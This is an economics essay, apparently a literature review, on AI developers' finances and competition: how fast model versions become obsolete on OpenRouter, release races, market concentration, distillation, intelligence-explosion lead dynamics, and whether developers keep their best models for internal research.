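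The most profitable level of training spending therefore depends on how much more customers will pay for higher quality. If the price rises with the logarithm of quality, Hao and Merrill calculate that this level grows at most 4.1-fold a year, given recent progress in chips and algorithms. Training compute has grown fivefold a year. They conclude that developers are spending too much, unless the price rises almost in proportion to quality.

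But the fivefold figure is for computing operations, while the limit applies to dollars. A dollar buys about 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending has grown only about 3.6-fold a year, within the limit. The case that developers are overspending would be stronger if chips stopped getting cheaper, because fivefold growth in compute would then require fivefold growth in spending, which exceeds the limit even if the price rises in full proportion to quality. If a developer has already used all the available training text, cheaper chips should lower its training bill, because a larger run would gain it nothing.

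Hao and Merrill leave out recursive self-improvement as well as competitors. For a developer's earnings, the missing competitors are probably the bigger omission.

### How fast customers leave

A trained model does not wear out, so its earning power falls only when customers find something better. Zhang and colleagues measured this economic depreciation on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from almost every AI company and switch between them by changing one line of text. They used archived web pages and the marketplace's own data to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, so an update counts as a new product.

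One study followed 62 frontier model versions, defined as those in the top tenth for capability at launch. It measured losses from four weeks after launch to give customers time to adopt each version. From that point, the median version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and 96 percent after a year.

To estimate who gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old kept a constant appeal if their prices had not changed. When the combined share of these baseline versions fell, other products must have become more attractive. Under this assumption, rivals' newer versions took 84 percent of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year, its own developer's newer versions took 14 percent, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none.

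The result depends on that assumption, though not very delicately. If the comparison group starts anywhere between 12 and 45 weeks of age, rivals take between 76 and 90 percent. If it starts at a year, they take only 53 percent, but few versions are old enough to make that comparison reliable. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for customers who prefer to stay with one company, rivals still took 79 percent, while the developer's own successors took about a third. (These add up to more than 100 percent because the older version would otherwise have gained some share.)

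Individual releases provide much weaker evidence. An incumbent's share fell by roughly 23 percent in the four weeks around a comparable rival release, but it also fell by roughly 21 percent in the rare periods without one. Incumbents also did not lose more when the new rival was more capable. Zhang and colleagues argue that the effects of successive releases overlapped, because each of the four leading models they examined faced between 48 and 74 comparable rivals. That is plausible, but it means the four-fifths figure rests on their accounting rather than on the observed effects of particular launches.

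Customers also benefited as the price of inference at a given quality fell by 71 percent a year. Work that cost $10 one January would have cost about $3 the next. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so customers mostly got the lower prices by moving to a newer one.

### Falling shares and steady sales

A version can lose nearly all its market share without losing much revenue if the market grows fast enough. Suppose it has 10 percent of a market worth $100 million a year, so it earns $10 million a year. A year later its share is 0.8 percent, but the market has grown twelvefold to $1.2 billion, so it still earns $9.6 million a year. Paid revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace similarly grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year was earning only 8 percent less than at the start.

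But OpenRouter probably grew unusually fast. At the slower rates at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew, the same loss of share would have reduced a version's revenue by 67 to 78 percent.

In another respect, OpenRouter's figures make developers' position look worse than it is. Buyers on the marketplace want to be able to switch models, whereas a large company that has spent months testing a model in its own systems may keep paying for it after a better one appears. The figures leave out such companies if they negotiate their own contracts. They also leave out people who use a developer's own app, where the developer usually moves everyone to the newest version. The old version then loses its traffic at once, but the developer keeps the customers.

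Customers who are slow to leave could matter a great deal to the largest developers. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year by the time of its filing, up from 950 in September 2025. But according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of its revenue comes from the tokens customers use, and less from subscriptions. A customer who pays by use can move work elsewhere without waiting for a subscription to end, so even large accounts may not be very secure.

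### A formula for obsolescence

Zhang and colleagues explain the loss of share with a standard model of consumer choice. A version's share is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on sale, and appeal grows exponentially with capability. If one version stands still while everything else improves, its share falls at the rate

θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is the sensitivity of demand to capability, s is the version's share, and g is the yearly growth in rivals' capability. When s is small, the rate of decay is roughly θg.

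They measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale and estimate θ at 2.74, so a lead of one unit multiplies a version's appeal by about 15. Rivals improve by 1.03 units a year, and the average frontier version has 1.6 percent of the market. Its share therefore decays at a continuous rate of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.78 a year. This gives a half-life of ln 2 / 2.78 years, or about 13 weeks, close to the 12 weeks they observed.

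The sensitivity differs between uses, and the formula can predict how quickly a version should lose share in each one.

| Use | Measured half-life | Predicted half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Finance | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Legal work | 22 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Role-play | 29 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Health | 38 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Translation | No decline | 22 weeks |

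The formula is about right on average across the twelve uses that Zhang and colleagues studied. It is much less reliable for a single use, and it clearly fails for translation. Customers were still adopting new models for translation during most of the first year, which may have hidden the later decline.

If an intelligence explosion doubled the pace of rivals' progress to 2.06 units a year, the decay rate would also double, to about 5.55, and the half-life would fall from 13 weeks to six and a half. After a year, a version would keep about 0.4 percent of its original share instead of 6 percent.

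This example extrapolates well beyond the data, because nobody has observed a market under those conditions. The sensitivity of demand might change, and it has already fallen from about 3.2 before May 2025 to about 2.6 afterwards. Customers also need time to test a new model, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of any shift in demand takes five and a half weeks to happen. If rivals released better models every few days, many customers would probably skip most of them. The formula also concerns only rivals' progress, so if just one developer sped up, its competitors' models would become obsolete faster, but its own would lose no more share to them than before.

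### What carries over to the next model

A version has to earn its money quickly because its life is so short. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, if the market does not grow, a version's lifetime revenue is worth only 0.4 years of sales at the rate it reaches four weeks after launch. If the market grows about as fast as the leading developers' revenue, the figure rises to between 0.53 and 0.65 years. Suppose a version in that growing market cost $500 million to train, and the developer keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of running it. Sales would have to reach an annual rate of about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion within a month of launch to cover the training cost.

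Many model versions seem to earn back the cost of their final training run. Among ten versions with a rough estimate of that cost, lifetime earnings at a 60 percent margin ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost, with a median of 2.6. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute as on final runs, so a version with median earnings would cover only about a quarter of its share of research compute.

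Developers can still profit because much of that research also helps with the next version. They keep the training methods, data, software and partly trained models after withdrawing a product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, brought in more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. The model had lost most of its value, but Anthropic had used the know-how behind it to help build the successor.

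To estimate how long know-how lasts, Zhang and colleagues studied 47 releases that moved a developer sharply forward relative to the five leading companies. On average, the gain was about half a unit of capability at first, a third of a unit after six months and a fifth after a year. From these and similar estimates, they conclude that know-how loses 40 to 50 percent of its value each year, compared with 96 percent for a version. The data are limited, and the true rate could be far lower or higher.

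The value of a developer's research at the end of a year depends on how much of it went into model versions and how much into know-how. No company discloses this split. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if all of OpenAI's $8.3 billion of research compute in 2025 had gone into versions, its models would have lost $6.8 billion of value that year, and its revenue would have fallen $3.2 billion short of covering this loss and the cost of running the models. If only a tenth had gone into versions and the rest into know-how, the shortfall would have been $0.6 billion. In both cases, leaving out the cost of serving free users turns the shortfall into a surplus before salaries and other expenses.

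Ordinary accounting rules would make these results look better. National statisticians usually assume that software lasts three to five years, but developers keep a version on sale for a median of 16 months. They announce its withdrawal at about 11 months, when it has earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace.

### The release race

Each new release brings fixed costs, such as safety testing and setting up servers, and a slightly better model attracts few extra customers. Zhang and colleagues show that a developer earns more by saving up improvements until the gain is large enough to justify a release, so progress reaches customers in steps.

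They then simulate a race between two identical companies. Every month, each company can pay to release a model at the current frontier or keep selling its old one. The table compares the number of releases per company each year with the number a cartel would choose to maximise joint profits, and the number a planner would choose if it also counted the benefits to customers.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Two competitors | Cartel | Planner |
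|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

The competitors take turns in the lead and never release in the same month, because a company gains more market share by getting ahead than it loses by falling behind. A company with 27 percent of the market gains 19 points, to 46 percent, if it moves 0.3 units ahead of its rivals, and loses 13 points, to 14 percent, if it falls 0.3 units behind. When a release costs between 1 and 3 percent of market revenue, the simulation doesn't settle into a stable pattern, because each company keeps changing its plan in response to the other.

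Real companies seem to release models closer together than the simulated ones do. At the lower costs in the table, each simulated company releases its model one or two months after its rival's. On OpenRouter, the market leader's frontier models typically appeared one week after a rival's.

Zhang and colleagues find that developers racing to build better models invest too little, although such races have a reputation for waste. Part of what a developer earns from a better model is profit taken from its competitors. Because this profit adds nothing to the total, it encourages too much investment. But customers also gain more from a better model than they pay for it, which encourages too little. Zhang and colleagues find that the profit taken from rivals is only 74 percent of the benefit that customers get without paying for it, so a planner would value a small gain in capability 17 percent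 more than the developer does.

The gap arises because some customers switch from free or open-weight models. These customers benefit from the improvement, but no competing developer loses profit when they switch. Under other plausible assumptions about prices and margins, the ratio ranges from 15 to 89 percent, so it stays below the level at which investment would be excessive.

This is good evidence against the idea that competition for customers by itself makes developers invest too much. But the calculation includes only developers' profits and the benefits to their customers. It omits any harm that a hurried release does to others, and a large enough harm would reverse the result.

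### The return to faster progress

Faster research can be extremely profitable for a single developer. Suppose the market is worth $100 billion a year, and AI researchers give the company with 27 percent of it a lead of 0.3 units, which is about three and a half months of progress at the present pace. The company's sales would at first rise by about $19 billion a year. The gain would shrink as competitors caught up, perhaps by half in 12 to 17 months.

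If every developer sped up equally, none would gain market share, and each version would become obsolete sooner. Suppose the market grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year, which is close to OpenAI's recent revenue growth. If a version's share of the market decays at a rate of 2.78 a year, its lifetime revenue is 1/(2.78 − 1), or 0.56 years of its initial sales. If progress and market growth both double in speed, lifetime revenue falls to 1/(5.55 − 2), or 0.28 years of initial sales. Developers could release twice as many versions, each earning half as much, but they would earn the same return only if each version also cost half as much to develop.

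Faster progress is therefore profitable for the industry as a whole if it makes the market grow enough, or if AI lowers the cost of each advance as quickly as it shortens the time that advance earns money. Automated researchers could make research labour and algorithms much cheaper. They would help less if a developer's main expense was chips for experiments, especially if it had committed years earlier to paying for them.

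A developer may have to speed up even if the industry would earn more at a slower pace. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula to estimate that a leading company would lose half its market share in about four months if it stopped improving its models while the others continued. If all the companies selling proprietary models stopped together while open-weight models kept improving, each would lose half its share to the open-weight models in about 16 months.

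Anthropic gives investors a similar argument. Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

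## Competition, profits and whether a lead grows

A developer that races to automate its own research is betting that the winner will keep a large share of the value of AI. That is far from certain, because rivals may copy a better model within months, and chip suppliers may take much of the revenue before then. An intelligence explosion would make that outcome more likely if a small lead in AI research grew into a large one.

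### Forces towards a few large firms

In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra first described the market (*Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 had no close competitor. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The best models had also become close substitutes. On a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers, OpenAI's best model would have beaten Google's only about 55 percent of the time.

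Korinek and Vipra still saw strong forces towards concentration. Training a model costs a great deal and running it costs much less, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, which favours companies that sell to many industries.

The number of companies that can survive depends on whether the market grows as fast as the cost of competing in it. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Six equal companies can break even. If earnings double every year while the cost triples, only four can break even a year later, and only two the year after. If earnings also triple, all six can stay. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether the market or the cost would grow faster.

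The number of leading developers seems to have fallen since then. Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects (2026) counted only Anthropic and OpenAI among the best closed developers (those that keep their models' parameters private), but expected Google to catch up.

Some of the survivors also own other parts of the supply chain. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and builds the models into its office software. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to stifle OpenAI. But such integration can lower prices, because a single owner doesn't need to add a profit margin at every stage.

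Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, examine what an imitator would lack. They start from an older theory of innovation, in which an inventor profits by keeping the knowledge private or by controlling the other things needed to sell the invention, which economists call complementary assets. Patents give AI developers little protection. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Secrecy works better because people learn much of the craft of training a model on the job, although they can change employers.

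Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect six complementary assets to matter more: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback. They suggest that strict safety requirements, even if well meant, might entrench the leading companies that hold these assets, much as Europe's privacy law increased concentration among web service providers.

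The leak of Meta's Llama model in March 2023 offers some evidence on the value of secrecy. A week after Meta began taking requests for access to the model, someone posted its parameters online. By the end of that year, start-ups and academic groups had based 30 percent of their new language models on Llama or models derived directly from it. The leak gave outsiders a good model to build on but not the data centres needed to train the next one, and customers still adopted products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

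Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken the others, and Meta was the obvious candidate. Meta has since wavered: *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it released its Muse Spark model in 2026 without downloadable parameters. Chinese companies have largely taken its place, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as particularly important providers of open-weight models.

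### How easily customers can switch

A concentrated market would not necessarily make the remaining developers rich. A company that uses a language model gains nothing when other companies use the same one, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. The company can also often switch suppliers by changing a setting. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude in *Three theses on AI value capture* that developers will struggle to lock customers in, and that open-weight models will limit what they can charge. In their example, MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

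A developer can charge 22 times as much as a competitor because token prices are often small compared with the value of the work. Suppose a frontier model does a job worth $100 to a customer, while an open-weight model does a slightly worse version, worth $90, for $1. The customer gains $89 by using the open-weight model, so the frontier developer can charge at most $11. This is eleven times the competitor's price, but the customer still keeps most of the value. If a second developer offers an equally good frontier model, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. If no other model can do the job at all, the limit rises to $100.

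A developer's profits therefore depend on its lead over the next-best model and on how much customers care about that lead. Lambert thinks that programmers care a great deal and would personally pay $2,000 a month for today's coding agents. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic will belong to an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while many smaller companies sell open-weight models at commodity prices for routine work. Lambert expects the open-weight businesses to be worth more in total, but that value to be spread among far more companies.

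Garicano and Saa-Requejo think demand for the very best model is mostly confined to coding. A tax authority might use AI to look for fraud, but it must still justify each decision legally and defend it on appeal. A six-month-old model may already be good enough at the analysis, in which case the newest one would add little.

Switching AI models can still be difficult for a company that has spent months learning how one behaves. Xu and colleagues study this in a two-period economic model, in which a developer sells to a company that builds products for end users, and a rival developer arrives in the second period. The first developer chooses its fee and how much technical information to publish. This information makes its model easier to adapt but also makes the rival's easier to adopt.

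If experience with one model hardly matters, the developer charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that the customer will leave. If experience matters more, the developer publishes less, so that leaving becomes harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its initial fee to get the customer used to the model, and can then publish more. A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. If the law made customers certain to leave, the developer would have no reason to offer the low initial fee, and customers might invest less in using AI.

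This is a theoretical result, and its importance depends on how specific the experience is. The fast turnover of models on the OpenRouter marketplace, described in the previous section, suggests that this kind of lock-in matters little to buyers there. Better AI might also weaken it, because agents that can write and test software could do much of the work of moving a product to another model.

### Copying the leader

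Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can still compete. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Smaller developers probably can't make up the difference by inventing better algorithms, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

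Reproducing the leaders' discoveries is easier. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But an imitator that learns exactly how a model works must still train its own, which might take three months, while the leaders keep improving. The leaders can also copy from smaller developers.

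The most useful shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. DeepSeek's R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 72 percent on a difficult science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. Distillation doesn't require much data. About four billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

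According to a guess in Epoch AI's essay, distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Some of the apparent gain may not be real, since distilled models tend to do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. Developing good reasoning still seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning.

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models is consistent with that guess. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January, or by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, 8 points correspond to about 3.4 times as much compute. If the open-weight developers really had a tenth of the leaders' compute, copying and greater efficiency would have made up for a factor of about three. (This is a rough comparison, because the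 tenfold gap is in some companies' total spending and the index covers only the best models.)

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail by about seven months in reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. On a later Interconnects podcast, Lambert put the best Chinese open-weight models four to six months behind the closed frontier and American ones eight to nine months behind.

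It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had narrowed since January 2025. In October, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) reported no visible tendency for closed models to extend their lead. But a reader who replied to Garicano and Saa-Requejo cited a US government evaluation of a DeepSeek model as evidence that Chinese models were falling further behind, and suspected that their developers' own scores were inflated. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects open-weight models to keep up in some areas but not others.

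Developers behind the leaders may not need to match them on every task to restrain prices. One software developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. With a price gap that large, a customer has good reason to use the expensive model only for the hardest work.

### Who receives the money

The figures in the previous section imply that compute and infrastructure took 48 cents of every dollar Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third, though part of that spending went to research on future models.

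Cloud companies pass much of this money on to chip makers. Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that AI chips used 9 percent of the capacity of one of TSMC's most advanced production processes in 2025, and that analysts expected this share to rise to 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027.

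They conclude that the profits from this shortage flow to TSMC, Nvidia and the makers of memory chips, but note that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of charging as much as buyers would pay. Rationing shifts part of the profit to whoever holds a contract at the lower price. A developer or cloud company that signed early could therefore gain from the shortage, while a newcomer would have to pay the full price or wait.

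The users' share is harder to measure because company accounts don't record what a product was worth to its buyers. For some work, falling prices give a lower bound on that share. At the 71 percent yearly fall measured on OpenRouter, work that cost $10 last year costs $2.90 now. A customer who paid $10 must have valued the work at $10 or more. If it is still as useful, that customer now gains at least $7.10 from it, more than twice what the seller receives.

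That calculation applies only to work that customers were already buying at the old price. Customers who started buying because the price fell may gain much less, and those who moved to a more expensive model may be paying as much as before. A business may also have to pass its savings on to its own customers. If every accounting firm uses the same AI, competition will lower accounting fees, and the firms' clients will get most of the benefit.

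Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the value to go to users, especially organisations that redesign their work around AI. Their case rests on economic theory and historical examples more than on measurement. One example is EMI, the electronics company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. By 1980 it needed a rescue because it had spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead of competitors.

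They allow for one important exception. Google stayed ahead of Microsoft in search because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. An AI developer could benefit from a similar loop if its models improved themselves, though its competitors might still keep up.

### A company that improves its own tools

Robin Hanson posed this question in a November 2008 post, during his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might take off. He imagined a venture capitalist reading a proposal from UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself and use the better tools to build even better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

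The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance. Tools have always helped make better tools, but the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three such bursts in human history have been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

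The closest real case Hanson could think of was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that even a visit to the future would not have helped much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

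Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. *Seq Rerun Engelbart* summarizes his argument as saying that the mouse made people more productive, but not much more productive at creating further gains. In the terms of the earlier sections, the loop's strength was far below 1. Yudkowsky thought that human brains had once displaced all competition because their output fed back into their own abilities much more strongly, and he expected the same of AI. Hanson did not see why an AI should have more of this cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools.

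Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed over how much competitors would learn from one another. Hanson listed the conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead, such as unequal resources and a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks reduce the lead because others can copy whoever is winning. Hanson attributed the wide spread of the gains from farming and industry mainly to such leaks, and took this as a good sign for the future. Yudkowsky accepted the list but expected AI projects to share less. He thought Engelbart might happily show the computer mouse to fellow scientists, but that projects with different values would be more secretive if each wanted to reach a decisive goal first.

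Later events have supported both of them to some extent. Most AI developers published their research quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Competition then made them secretive, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But ideas have continued to leak, and rivals have stayed within months of the leaders.

Hanson's explanation of why Engelbart failed would also apply less to automated research. A developer that could run a million AI researchers might find thousands of small improvements by itself, but it would still lack what a large community of users discovers by trying a tool on problems its makers never thought of.

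### Two firms three months apart

To see how an intelligence explosion would affect a small lead, suppose two firms follow the same path, one three months behind the other. The follower's software starts at level 1 and the leader's at 1.25. The table shows the leader's level divided by the follower's under three kinds of growth. In the final column, leaks also close half of the proportional gap every six months.

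| Time | Straight-line growth | Exponential growth | Accelerating growth | Accelerating growth with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.23 |
| 9 months | 1.14 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 11 months | 1.13 | 1.25 | 4 | 1.7 |

Under straight-line growth, each firm adds one unit a year, so a gap of 0.25 units matters less and less as both grow. Under exponential growth, both firms improve by 25 percent every three months, so the ratio between them stays the same.

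The accelerating case uses the equation dS/dt = 0.8S², under which the leader's software would become infinite after a year. The ratio is 1 + 3/m, where m is the number of months left before that point. It is 1.5 with six months left and 4 with one month left.

In the first three cases, the follower never falls more than three months behind. Under accelerating growth, those three months contain more and more progress. If the software reached a limit at level 15, the leader would get there after 11 months and the follower after 14, which would end the lead. Being first would benefit the leader only if it could use the time ahead to do something the follower couldn't undo, such as winning customers who would not leave or securing most of the available chips.

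Even a fourfold lead might not be enough to drive out competitors. If the levels in the table measure algorithmic efficiency, a fourfold lead corresponds to about 9 points on the Epoch index, close to the present gap between closed and open-weight models. One week before the leader's software became infinite, its lead would be 14-fold, or about 17 points. A market might therefore look quite competitive until very late in an explosion.

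Leaks reduce the lead only while copying is faster than progress. In the final column, the ratio falls slightly for about four months and then starts to rise, because the rate of copying stays the same while research accelerates. But AI might speed up copying too, since a follower could use its own models to reproduce published results and test thousands of guesses about what the leader did.

The gap in capability can therefore widen even if the lag in months stays the same. If the pace of progress at the frontier has doubled, as METR found at Anthropic, a four-month lag today represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before. To find out whether the leaders are pulling away, researchers need to track the difference in capability as well as the delay.

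### Learning from the leader's models

The two firms in the table have the same resources, but real leaders often have more compute. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the developer with the best internal models improves fastest and pulls further ahead, as long as research does not get harder too quickly. Epoch AI's essay similarly argues that a developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, so its capability lead could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same.

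Parker Whitfill doubts that self-improvement makes a lead permanent. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to develop GPT-7, and GPT-7 to develop GPT-8, a competitor with access to GPT-8 could use it to develop the next model without having paid for the previous two generations. The competitor might then overtake OpenAI at a fraction of the cost.

This works only if the competitor can use the leader's best model in large enough quantities. OpenAI could start developing GPT-9 before selling GPT-8, or could keep GPT-8 for itself, which the next section discusses. A competitor could get around this by stealing the model's parameters, but would still need chips to run it. Whitfill's argument is therefore strongest for models that anyone can use in large quantities, where it gives good reason to doubt that a lead would grow automatically. Lambert likewise calls claims that self-improvement will give closed developers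 an unassailable advantage "overblown."

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds that leaks can affect the whole industry's pace as well as the competitors' ranking. Each developer in the model has a reproduction number, which works much like the loop's strength in the earlier sections and has the same threshold of 1.

Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so an improvement of 1 unit leads to 0.7 units in the next cycle, then 0.49, and so on. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But if each also gains 0.4 units from every unit of improvement at the other, and both start with an improvement of 1 unit, each will improve by 1.1 units in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after that, so together they can sustain an acceleration.

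Burtsev simulates several such industries. In one, three closed laboratories share little, and their capabilities gradually diverge. In another, three developers share a great deal. The sharing industry puts in 20 percent less research effort than the closed one, but gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years rather than 6.1.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback, the amount of sharing and the positions of the two milestones, and says that no direct estimates exist for several of the most important values. The closed laboratories also diverge largely because the starting assumptions put the leader exactly at the threshold of 1 and the other two below it. The simulation does show that sharing can, in principle, set off an acceleration that no single developer could sustain.

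Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could counter the intelligence feedback loop by requiring developers to share their research and quickly give outsiders access to their best tools. This should help followers catch up, but in Burtsev's model it could also push an industry over the threshold.

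## Selling the best model or keeping it for internal use

Rivals can use the leading developer's best model to catch up only if that developer sells it. Selling the model also uses chips that could otherwise run automated researchers. As those researchers improve, a developer gains more by keeping its best model and its chips for itself, but someone still has to pay for the chips.

### Customers or researchers

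Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains that technology companies generally treat servers, electricity and staff as fixed costs, so they run their servers at full capacity and take whatever extra revenue they can get. A developer that is short of AI chips has to weigh that revenue against its own research, because its researchers can't use the compute that serves customers.

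Moving a block of chips from customers to research pays if

m × V > k × R

Here m is the number of months of extra progress the block provides, V is what one such month is worth to the company, R is the revenue the company gives up, and k is the value of a dollar today. For a company with plenty of cash, k is 1, and it is higher for one that is short of cash.

In an invented example, a developer has six blocks of chips, and it can use each one for either research or customers for a year. The first block it moves to research adds two months of progress, and the next five add 1.5, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4 months, because researchers run their most promising experiments first. Each block would earn $2.5 billion from customers, and a month of progress is worth $4 billion. The fourth block is then worth $3 billion in research, more than it would earn from customers, but the fifth is worth only $2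 billion. The developer should therefore use four blocks for research and two for customers.

| Developer's position (all numbers invented) | Revenue per block | Value of a month's progress | Blocks for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead over two rivals | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | 4 |
| Long lead over everyone | $7 billion | $4 billion | 1 |
| Tied with five rivals who copy slowly | $1 billion | $4 billion | 6 |
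| Tied with five rivals who copy quickly | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 3 |
| Narrow lead, but short of cash (k = 2) | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | 2 |

A long lead favours selling, because customers will pay a high price for something they can't get elsewhere. More rivals can favour either choice. They drive prices down, so the developer gives up less by not selling, but if they quickly copy its discoveries, those discoveries are worth less too. The developer in the third row would have no revenue, so unless investors kept funding it, it would soon run short of cash and have to sell again.

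An intelligence explosion would favour research. If each block bought twice as much progress, the developer with the narrow lead would move all six.

Real values for these terms are hard to find. One researcher guessed in an interview that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. Anthropic earned only $1.72 in revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026, so if that guess is right, research looks like a much better use of compute than selling the model. But the $1 million is a real saving only if the company would otherwise have hired those researchers, and the first hour of automated research is probably worth far more than the last.

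OpenAI's behaviour is more informative. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. OpenAI gave up this revenue only if it had customers waiting for the capacity. It did a year earlier, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them (Fortune, 2025).

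### Reasons to withhold

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what developers would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep it for internal use, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed, so the interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how common each view is.

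The most common argument against selling the model, which came up in 12 interviews, was that it would help competitors. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the new Astra model had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post, in which he also wrote that Astra had let OpenAI bring some of its plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was praising a product that OpenAI had just put on sale, so the figure may be an overestimate. The decision to sell Astra also suggests that OpenAI thought the advantage was worth less than the revenue.

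Withholding the best model also makes it harder for others to distill. One of the researchers expected developers to keep their largest models for internal use and sell only cheaper ones they had distilled themselves.

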